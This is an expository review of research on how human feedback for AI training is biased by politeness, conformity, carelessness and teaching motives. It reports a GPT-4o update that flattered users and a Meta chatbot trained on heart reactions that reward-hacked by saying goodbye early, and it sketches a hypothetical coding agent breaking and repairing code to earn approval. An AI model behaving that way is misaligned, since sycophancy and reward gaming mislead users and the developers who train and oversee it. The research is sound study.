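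Researchers have long worried about demand effects, in which participants guess what a study is meant to show and act accordingly. Recent attempts to measure these effects have been fairly reassuring. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran 11 standard tasks and told participants which way the researchers expected them to behave. From these mild hints, they estimated that demand could shift behavior by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. Explicitly asking participants for a favor had considerably more effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the purpose. The results hardly changed, and even offering money for the expected answers did not reliably produce them.

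Neither set of experiments involved AI outputs, and paid annotation differs from a one-off survey in ways that could make the problem worse. Survey participants have to guess what the researcher wants, whereas annotators can read it in written guidelines, which are closer to an outright request than to a hint. Annotators also have good reason not to annoy whoever approves their work, because rejections can disqualify them from later jobs. Liu, Wang and colleagues, for example, accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had a 99% approval rate, which allows about ten rejections per thousand tasks.

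The resulting bias may be toward conformity rather than kindness. Suppose an annotator prefers answer B but thinks most of her colleagues will choose A. If her employer checks her work against theirs, she does better by choosing A. When many annotators reason this way, agreement rises but the developer learns less about what they think. Sometimes the developer wants conformity. If a company needs consistent judgments of medical accuracy, an annotator who sets aside her own taste to follow the guidelines is doing the job well.

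Reluctance to contradict an employer might also explain some of the silence in Wu's experiment, where participants didn't object to most of the swapped choices. Eleven of the 50 participants objected to at least one swap as it happened. Nine more said nothing during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterward. They may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have helped them work it out.

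Wu says that demand effects cannot explain the result, but bases this on earlier research on choice blindness and did not test it directly. Participants who noticed a swap but kept quiet at the time could account for at most about a third of the 182 unreported swaps, because 120 of them came from the 30 participants who never mentioned a swap, even in the questionnaire. This assumes that none of those 30 were still hiding what they had noticed. Whether workers miss an error or stay silent about it hardly matters to a developer, since the wrong label remains in the data either way.

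### Raters who have no settled opinion

A rating can be wrong even when the annotator has no audience in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the responses developers collect do not express preferences. They distinguish several causes that would all look like bad labels to a developer. An annotator may have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. Another may form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and form a different one next week. A third may have a firm opinion but have read "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

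They looked for these problems in two public datasets in which the same people had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 out of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

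The researchers found 44 cases in the first dataset where someone gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that 25 came from people with no real opinion and 14 from opinions made up on the spot. Four looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real view that hadn't yet settled. The researchers inferred these explanations largely from the kind of content being rated, and nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking.

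In the second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Annotators who were less consistent than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those who were more consistent.

The direction of the bias alone does not reveal a motive. The lenient raters may not have wanted to seem prudish, but carelessness can produce the same bias. Suppose a request deserves an 80. A careful rater gives it about 80. A rater who chooses a number at random half the time will average 65, because random answers on this scale average 50. That makes a gap of 15 points without anyone being lenient. Whether carelessness accounts for the real gap depends on how many of the requests deserved high ratings.

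Ghafouri and colleagues, like Wu, did not vary who could see the ratings, so their results don't directly show whether raters were managing an impression. Social motives may still affect raters who have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues note from earlier survey research that such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. That would explain why they give a rating, but not why they choose 50 rather than 100.

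Filtering out inconsistent raters could also fail to remove social bias. A rater who always adds ten points out of kindness will score the same exchange the same way every time and so pass any consistency test. If a developer discards the erratic raters, the consistently kind ones make up a larger share of those left. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about annotators who consistently misread the question, and they leave open whether filtering would improve reward models trained on the data.

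### Flattered users who mean it

Perhaps the best-known failure of user feedback may have had nothing to do with politeness. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and it noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. In trials before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

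OpenAI's account does not support the idea that people are too nice to chatbots. Someone who clicks thumbs-up because she enjoyed hearing that her business plan is brilliant has reported her reaction truthfully. She would probably have clicked the same button if she were certain nobody would see it, so the click is not a social signal. The mistake was to treat her enjoyment as a measure of the answer's quality.

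The two motives can mix. People often return compliments, so some users may have approved of the chatbot because it had approved of them. Thumbs-up counts cannot separate the motives, but experiments that vary who sees a rating could. Complete privacy would not change the rating from the user with the business plan. She might answer differently if the company asked her again six months later, when she knew how the plan had turned out.

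## What facial and emoji reactions tell a learning system

Developers could replace rating buttons with a system that learns from users' facial expressions, which takes no extra effort from the user. The research on smiling gives some reason to doubt that people are franker in their expressions than in their ratings, since they aim many of their expressions at each other. Two experiments published in 2020 tested whether a system could learn from faces anyway. In one, the researchers told some participants that their expressions would count as feedback, while in the other they asked for no feedback at all.

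### Expressions people made on purpose

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Each visitor watched Mario and pressed one key to approve of what he had just done or another to disapprove. The program used these keypresses to estimate how much approval each action would earn in each situation, and chose the action with the highest estimate. People need a moment to react, so the program spread the credit for each keypress over Mario's last few actions.

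The 561 participants were 6 to 72 years old and mostly came with family or friends. Up to four people trained their own programs in the same room, facing away from one another, each with a camera pointed at their face. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. The control group used only the keys. The researchers told the second group that happy and sad expressions would also train the program, and to make a face to match each keypress. The third group saw a leaderboard with the names, scores and ranks of everyone training in the room. The fourth group had both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces. In all four conditions, only the keypresses actually trained the program, because reading faces in real time in a busy museum was too difficult.

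Software tracked 512 points on each face for the two seconds around each keypress. Visitors who thought their faces would count moved their mouths more than the control group did. Competition increased movement across almost the whole face, and competitors who also thought their faces would count moved their mouths, upper cheeks and foreheads even more.

Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from the face alone which key the person had pressed, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

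| Condition | Participants kept | Accuracy for approval | Accuracy for disapproval | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | .62 | .69 | .66 |
| Told that faces would count | 100 | .65 | .73 | .70 |
| Competing | 135 | .75 | .70 | .73 |
| Both | 154 | .79 | .75 | .78 |

A guess that is right 78% of the time would carry about three times as much information about the keypress as one that is right 66% of the time (about 0.24 bits versus 0.08), if the two keys were equally common and the network's mistakes were evenly split between them.

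Performed expressions can therefore be easier to read than spontaneous ones, because someone who wants to be understood exaggerates and uses the same expression for the same meaning each time. A developer who tried to remove everything people do for an audience might throw away useful information. However, the visitors who thought their faces would count were mostly trying to teach the program. An expression meant to impress someone else in the room might be just as easy to read but much less informative about Mario.

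The experiment could not have detected that problem, because the network was meant to predict the visitor's keypress, not the visitor's private opinion. If a boy approved of everything his program did because his father was in the room, he might smile each time he pressed the approval key, and the network's predictions would all be correct. Some of the improvement may also have come simply from people following the instruction to match their faces to the keys. Competition raised accuracy more than the instruction did, but a leaderboard excites people as well as giving them an audience. Li and colleagues compared each accuracy with random guessing but reported no test of the differences between conditions.

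They also retrained the game programs on the recorded sessions, using the network's guesses in place of the real keypresses. In the first three conditions, the programs did little better than programs trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for programs that received the correct approvals and disapprovals. This was still easier than learning from faces in daily life, because the network only had to interpret expressions made at the moment of a keypress and never had to work out whether a smile was about Mario or something else.

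### Expressions nobody asked for

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach. They recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12, paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions, and kept whatever the taxi earned. The researchers handed out and took away poker chips after each session to make the money feel real.

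This payment scheme gave the researchers good independent reason to believe they knew what each person wanted, which ratings do not provide. They could label a face by whether the participant had just gained $6, lost $1 or lost $5. Software measured facial muscle and head movements, and a neural network learned to estimate from these which of the three events had occurred. The network had no information about the taxi or the map.

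To interpret a new recording, the system considered all six ways of matching the three kinds of object to the three amounts of money. If the taxi hit an object and the person then looked the way people usually do after losing $5, the system raised the probability of the matches that gave that object a value of −$5. It combined the evidence from all the collisions using Bayes' rule and chose the most probable match.

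The system ranked the objects significantly better than chance on sessions held back from training, which involved the same 17 people. The task is hard for humans too. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the objects from the faces. Their rankings correlated with the true ones at .21 on average, and only one of the six clearly beat chance.

Cui and colleagues also let the taxi learn from live reactions. In nine of ten sessions with new people, it finished with a positive score. In seven, the system's most probable match led to the best driving, though the evidence was strong in only three. They then adapted the network to judge clips of a robot arm sorting recycling. When they pooled reactions from 14 people in the original group, the network's ranking of eight clips correlated at .70 with what the robot had actually earned.

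Smiles were among the most common reactions, but they were not strongly linked to either gains or losses. Nods tended to occur around gains and frowns around losses. Several earlier systems had counted a smile as approval, which would have been a mistake here.

The researchers recorded participants in an isolated room and told them only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes". Participants had little reason to teach, but they knew that someone would probably watch the video, and merely believing they had an audience had made Fridlund's students smile more. A participant who has just lost $5 may smile ruefully for whoever sees the recording. That could explain why smiles didn't track earnings, but so could real amusement at a taxi that keeps hitting parked cars. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because everyone had the same potential audience.

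A system that learns what faces mean from known outcomes can use even insincere faces, as long as people react the same way later, when the outcomes are unknown. If people reliably smile ruefully after a crash, the network can treat that smile as evidence of a crash. But a network trained on people alone with a research camera could misread reactions in a living room with the family watching. The live sessions are slightly reassuring because they took place in homes with unpaid friends of the researchers, but there were only ten of them, and nobody compared the two settings directly.

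### Reactions to robots' mistakes

More recent research mostly uses faces and voices to detect mistakes, not as a reward for training. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. When a person's face or remarks suggested that something had gone wrong, the robot paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used one that waited for them to report errors. The first robot caught every error that its users noticed, on average about two seconds sooner than the second.

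One participant said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong", and was relieved when the robot detected the mistake. This is only one person, but it suggests that facial expressions can reveal complaints that people are too polite to make. However, a user might also be too polite to admit the mistake when the robot asked about it. If the user answered that all was well, the system became less sensitive to that person's expressions for a while, so it would be more likely to miss the next mistake.

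Outside the laboratory, smiles are again hard to interpret. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and recorded 39 visits by 49 people. Customers smiled in response to 60% of the robot's errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of visits. A first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds and a visit more than five minutes, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and smiling may still have been more frequent around errors. Grimaces were a much clearer sign of an error, because they followed 21% of errors and never occurred at other times.

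Customers said much more aloud when they came in groups. Groups volunteered information about 96% of errors, such as what had caused them, while people on their own did so for 15%. The researchers did not assign people to come alone or in groups, and most people talk less when there is nobody to talk to, so the gap is unsurprising. But a business that judged the robot by spoken complaints would wrongly conclude that it worked much better for customers who came alone. Groups also talked far more about things unrelated to the robot, saying about four such sentences per minute compared with one every ten minutes for people on their own.

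Earlier research described in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) found that no two participants reacted the same way to the same error. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neck-worn camera to detect robot errors from bystanders' expressions. Their method worked especially well on people whose reactions were already in its training data. A system that learns from faces may therefore need some time with each user before it can be trusted.

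Misreading a face matters less if the system uses the expression only to choose its next reply. A misread smile would then spoil one reply, whereas a system trained with smiles as reward would repeat the mistake with everyone. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) gave an AI tutor information about simulated students' expressions to guide its replies, without retraining the tutor.

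### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta AI's users give hearts without being asked, so a heart is more like a smile than a rating. Han and colleagues found that only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

Hearts were chosen over other signals because they were numerous enough to train on, seemed unambiguously positive, and were linked to whether people came back. When the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up.

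Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model trained on these hearts scored the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. Meta had also tested with real users ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which were trained to earn hearts. The reward model scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of .95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed in those tests.

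Han and colleagues next trained three new versions of the chatbot. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing |
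|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The larger increase is well established, but the smaller one is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were about as long as before. They also ended replies with roughly half as many follow-up questions. Sometimes they tried to end a conversation that had barely begun. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot answered that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

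This is reward hacking, and it arose because replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the researchers reported no repetitive goodbyes or visible reward hacking, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled.

The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts, however. At the highest weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as an average reply to receive a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts per million, out of a total increase of 280. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Banning the word "bye" would have left most of the effect in place, even though the goodbyes were its most obvious symptom.

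### What a good prediction of hearts shows

A correlation of .95 is impressive, even though it comes from only ten versions of the chatbot and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .80 to .99. It shows that the reward model could predict how many hearts a new version would get, but it doesn't explain why people give them.

Someone could have predicted quite accurately which bowlers would smile by looking only at whether they were facing their friends, but those predictions would not have measured how well anyone had bowled. Similarly, if people used hearts only to say goodbye, an accurate reward model would just detect goodbyes, and its scores would still rise and fall with the number of hearts.

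The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after Meta trained chatbots to maximize its scores. Its average score rose by about 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. This reward hacking therefore came more from assuming that more hearts meant better answers than from errors in predicting hearts.

Other results support this interpretation. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them. At the highest weight on hearts, helpfulness fell by 16%, as scored by the reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. Part of that decline could mean that users and annotators want different things, but users who greet a chatbot probably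 don't want it to reply with a goodbye.

### A social convention or a satisfied user

There are at least two explanations for why replies that say goodbye attract hearts. People may add a heart as a social convention, much as they wave to a departing guest whether or not they enjoyed the visit. Or people may end the conversation once they have what they wanted, and some of them express their satisfaction by leaving a heart on the last reply, which happens to contain the goodbye.

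Satisfaction alone could easily double the rate of hearts on a chatbot's goodbyes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user, and the chatbot says goodbye at the end of 80 of those and 20 of the others. Five percent of satisfied users put a heart on the last reply, whatever it says, and nobody else does. The 100 goodbyes then receive 4 hearts, a rate of 4%, while all 1,000 final replies receive 20 hearts, a rate of 2%. Goodbyes get hearts at twice the overall rate even though saying goodbye doesn't affect anyone's reaction. If the chatbot said goodbye in every conversation, the total would still be 20 hearts.

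If hearts are a conventional response to goodbyes, more goodbyes should produce more hearts. Meta's experiment can't show whether this happens, even though the versions that said goodbye more often received more hearts. Training also changed the chatbot's tone and follow-up questions, and the expected effect of the goodbyes was too small to detect among everything else.

The remaining evidence is mixed. Hearts are linked to users returning, which fits the idea that hearts express satisfaction, but people who enjoy treating a chatbot as a companion may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Meta's observation that people also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct fits the same idea. Hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations, which fits somewhat better with the idea that giving them is a convention. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social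 Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for AI agents that describe emoji reactions as "lightweight social signals" that people use to acknowledge a message. This also fits a convention, but it is weak support because the instructions show only what their writer believed about people.

People usually leave chatbots without saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of conversations and found a farewell from the user in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them. The share was above half in some of the longest conversations. People who are enjoying themselves may stay longer and then leave politely, or people who treat the chatbot as a social partner may do both. Long conversations also contain more messages in which a farewell might appear. Heart reactions given at a farewell therefore probably come disproportionately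 from a courteous minority of users.

A polite ending does not always mean that the user is satisfied. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small language models that worked for simulated users during the day and were retrained each night on the attempts that the users seemed to have liked. In an online shopping task, one version of the system that interpreted reactions classified polite ways of giving up as approval, and three of five models collapsed after the first night of training. In another task, 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Those customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, so they did not know they were thanking it for a failure. Because the users were simulated, these results show how much politeness could harm training, but not how often real people are polite about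 failure.

Meta's data don't show which explanation is right, and both are probably true of some users. Either one can produce the same reward hacking, because the training method credits the heart to the message it is attached to. If satisfied users put a heart on the last reply because of help they got earlier, the chatbot learns to imitate the last reply. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether feedback refers to the latest reply or to something earlier in the conversation.

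The right remedy depends on the explanation. If hearts express satisfaction with a whole conversation, a developer should share the credit among all the replies in it. If users send hearts at the end of a conversation by convention, sharing the credit would spread the error, and the developer should instead give less weight to those hearts. To help decide between the explanations, the chatbot could add a goodbye to its last reply in a randomly chosen half of the cases where a user signs off, leaving the reply otherwise unchanged. More hearts in that half would show that the goodbye itself prompts them, since users in both halves would have been equally satisfied before reading it.

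## How people change their rewards and corrections when they are teaching

A user who puts a heart on a goodbye is responding to the conversation that is ending, whether out of satisfaction or courtesy. A user who knows that the system is learning may instead be thinking about the next conversation. She might give a decent translation a thumbs-down because it repeats a mistake she has pointed out before. She is using the rating to teach the system, rather than to report her opinion of the translation or to present herself in a certain way.

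Researchers could help separate these motives by changing what a user believes about the learner or about who sees her feedback. If she knew the system had stopped learning, she would have no reason to teach, but she could still report her opinion or try to impress someone. She could still teach if she knew nobody else would see her feedback, but she could then impress only herself. So far, researchers have mostly varied what people believe about the learner, not who they think will see their feedback.

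### Praise as a reward or as a message

Praise could be a reward, like food, which the learner tries to get as much of as possible. Or it could be a message that the last action was right, meant for a learner who wants to do the right thing. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a student called Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work. If Allen had only wanted praise, he would now have no reason to write clearly. He continues to do so because he took the praise as information about good writing.

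Ho and colleagues argue that feedback from other people works best when the learner treats it as information. They add that machines built to maximize the rewards people give them often unlearn what people taught them or pick up unintended behavior.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported an earlier experiment that tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Participants recruited online trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. The dogs moved one tile at a time on a small grid. After each step, the participant chose a response on a continuous scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing (0) and praise to a few treats (+1).

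Suppose the owner of one such dog, Fido, gives 1 point for each of three steps along the path, takes away 1 point for each of two steps through the garden, and gives 1 point when Fido steps back onto the path. Entering the house earns 5 points and ends the session. Every good step earns praise and every bad one a scolding, but Fido can earn more by walking in circles than by going home. Going straight home earns him 3 + 5 = 8 points. If he instead follows the path most of the way, cuts back through the garden and starts again, he earns 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 points per lap. After five laps he has 10 points, and he can keep going.

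Whether he does so depends on how much he cares about later rewards. A reward-maximizing learner values each step by the rule

value of a step = feedback for that step + γ × value of the best next step

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of a reward now. In this example, the two plans are worth:

| γ | Going straight home | Circling forever |
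|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 34.0 |

A patient Fido therefore never goes home. A bigger treat at the door would help only if he were not too patient, because the value of circling grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The owner could remove the reward for circling by taking away at least 2 points for each step in the garden, so that a lap earned nothing. If Fido instead treated feedback as a message, he would look only at the response to each step. He would learn that stepping into the garden is wrong and walking toward the house is right, so he would have no reason to circle.

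### How people trained the dogs

In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 different dogs. Each dog took a single step, and together the steps covered every possible move on the grid. Ho and colleagues then added up each person's responses along a loop like Fido's. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, which means a reward-maximizing dog could exploit the loop they had set up.

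Most participants (92%) said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which implies that a dog would find the loop worthwhile. This is evidence against the explanation that participants assumed dogs can't plan that far ahead. They apparently expected the dogs to take praise as a message.

Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximizing learner. Seventeen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house. A learner that treated this feedback as a message would still conclude that pacing up and down the path is fine. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching in stages, starting with staying out of the garden. Perhaps some of them also felt mean withholding praise from a dog that had done nothing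 wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers had scripted its movements so that it seemed to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. Participants' responses to that walk still totaled +0.67 on average, though the total was positive for only 24 of the 37. As the dog improved, people gave less praise for the same correct steps, perhaps to wean it off rewards. A system that treated praise as a measure of how good each step was would rate those steps lower over time.

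*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three further sets of experiments in which people were again strongly biased toward using feedback as a message. These findings don't rule out self-presentation, because the researchers could see everyone's responses. A participant who scolded gently to avoid seeming cruel would have done so throughout.

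A developer can avoid the praise loop by treating each piece of feedback as a judgment of one action rather than a reward to accumulate. The Super Mario program that museum visitors trained worked roughly this way, since it chose the action it predicted they would approve of most. The risk is greater for AI agents that take many steps and receive approval along the way. In principle, a coding agent that maximized total approval could repeatedly break and repair a program to gain approval for each repair.

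### Giving up money to train an AI

People also change their own choices when they think an AI is learning from them. The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum.

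In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 offers for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. (Ho here is Chien-Ju Ho, not Mark Ho, who led the dog-training research.) The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI, but not how the AI would learn. They did not mention training to the control group.

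In the first experiment, the participants who were training an AI expected to play against it in a later session. In the second, some expected to meet it, while others knew that only other people would. The paper shows acceptance rates in graphs and does not list them, but its test statistics imply roughly these differences from the control group, in standard deviations:

| What participants believed | People training an AI | Unfair offers accepted | Fair offers accepted |
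|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: they would meet the AI | 110 | −0.36 | no clear difference |
| Experiment 2: they would meet the AI | 127 | −0.62 | −0.47 |
| Experiment 2: only others would meet it | 107 | −0.69 | −0.29 |

People who thought they were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers in every case. In the second experiment they also accepted fewer fair ones, apparently because they were less willing to take $4. An AI trained on their choices would overestimate how much money people normally give up to avoid an unfair split.

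Participants gave up real money by rejecting unfair offers, but very little of it. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink if training an AI properly cost a day's pay.

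In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended this to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Again, people who thought they were training an AI changed their choices whether or not they stood to benefit directly. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time still showed the change.

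Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. It means that the same people's later choices are not a clean comparison for a developer who wants to know what people would have chosen if no AI had been learning from them. The developer would need a separate group that had never trained the system.

### Why trainers reject more offers

There are at least three possible explanations for why participants reject unfair offers. They might hope for better offers from the AI later, want to teach it a norm of fairness for its own sake, or want to look fair to whoever sees their choices.

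Hope of better offers is unlikely to explain the first experiment, because people who would never meet the AI they trained rejected about as many unfair offers as people who would. Those who would meet it did have a financial reason to reject unfair offers. The later session paid 15% of one round's earnings, so if the AI's offers rose from $2 to $5, a participant who accepted them would earn an extra 45 cents after sacrificing five. It is also unlikely that people trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were similar.

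Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, set up an even better test by making fairness unprofitable both immediately and later. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers, knowing that they or other people would make offers to it in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would have paid participants immediately and taught the AI to accept them too, which would benefit whoever made it offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people were relying more on intuition than on calculation.

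Together, these experiments rule out future payoff as the whole explanation, but a study with a different game found that self-interest mattered a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) paired students at a German university. One member of each pair, the dictator, chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st, which also counted for payment. The table shows how often dictators chose the option that was better for them and worse for their partner.

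| What the dictator knew | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| The algorithm would choose for the dictator's own pair | 66.0% |
| It would also choose for a future pair | 68.3% |
| The dictator would also get half of the future dictator's payoff | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of getting half of the future partner's payoff instead | 48.4% |
| The algorithm would choose only for the dictator's own pair, with a 50% chance of swapping the two payoffs | 58.2% |

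Dictators became more generous when they might end up in the worse position themselves, but not when they learned that the algorithm would affect strangers in the future. Even when positions could be swapped, the selfish options paid more on average, so the dictators were not simply maximizing their expected earnings. They may have disliked the risk, or the possible swap may have made them think about what it was like to be the partner.

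This is a problem for the idea that people generally want to teach machines to be fair, but the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. All of Klockmann and colleagues' dictators, including those in the first row, knew that an algorithm was learning from them. If knowing this made people fairer, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not show it. With 34 dictators in each of the first two groups, the experiment could also have missed a fall of about ten percentage points in selfish choices. Participants earned about €13 on average, so generosity cost them more than it cost people playing for cents.

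### Teaching fairness or looking fair

It is harder to separate a wish to teach from a wish to look fair. WashU's article on the 2024 experiments says that participants adjusted their behavior "to appear more fair and just", which attributes a motive to them. But according to the same article, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool said the experiments might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

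In the 2023 experiments, only the participants who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in each round, with a caption saying that their choices were training an AI. The picture was meant as a reminder of the training, but it could also have made people feel watched and encouraged them to look fair. An unseen audience was enough to affect Fridlund's students. The difference between these participants and the control group could therefore reflect the training, the feeling of being watched, or both.

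A wish to look fair would explain two other results at least as well as a wish to teach. People kept rejecting unfair offers after training had ended, when they could no longer teach the AI but researchers could still see their choices. They also rejected unfair offers when nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, so no one would obviously benefit from the training. However, habit could explain the first result, and in the second, people may have thought that an AI should learn what is fair even if nobody uses it.

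In a more recent study, *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether their choices would train an AI, and whether to read about how. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. This suggests that just knowing an AI is learning from them does not make people want to look fair, since otherwise both groups should have changed.

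This evidence is only suggestive, because participants chose whether to read the information. People who care a lot about fairness may be more likely to read it, and might have rejected more offers anyway. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared brief and detailed explanations and found similar reading times and changes in behavior.

An experiment could separate the wish to teach from the wish to look fair by randomly assigning people to four groups. Half would believe that their choices were training an AI, and half would not. Within each half, some would believe that a researcher would see their choices next to their names, and the others that the computer would keep only the group's total. Everyone would see the same screen, without a webcam. If people want to teach, believing they are training an AI should increase rejections by about the same amount in private as in public.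 If they want to look fair, it should increase rejections only in public.

Each person should be in only one group, because the habit that Treiman and colleagues found could carry over from one condition to the next. If a wish to look fair explained the whole effect, researchers would need about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the first 2023 experiment. About 75 per group would be enough for effects as large as those in the second experiment.

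Even in private, an increase could come from people who want to see themselves as fair. For most developers, this motive would matter less than the main result, since feedback that stays the same in private is not meant to impress the company or other users. Whether a system should learn the fairness that people display in public is a separate question.

### What users correct, and what they let pass

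When a user corrects a chatbot in words, the correction contains much more information than a rejected offer, because the user usually says what is wrong and often what would be right. The user's motive therefore matters less for judging whether the correction is accurate. If someone tells a chatbot that a treaty dates from 1648 and not 1684, a developer can check the date without knowing whether the user wanted to fix the answer, teach the chatbot or impress a colleague. Motives probably have more influence on which mistakes users mention.

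There is little direct evidence about that choice. In roughly a quarter of the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, something went wrong and the user did not directly try to fix it. The figures do not show why, but some users may have corrected the text themselves, which is often quicker than explaining the mistake, and others may have started again, not noticed or not cared.

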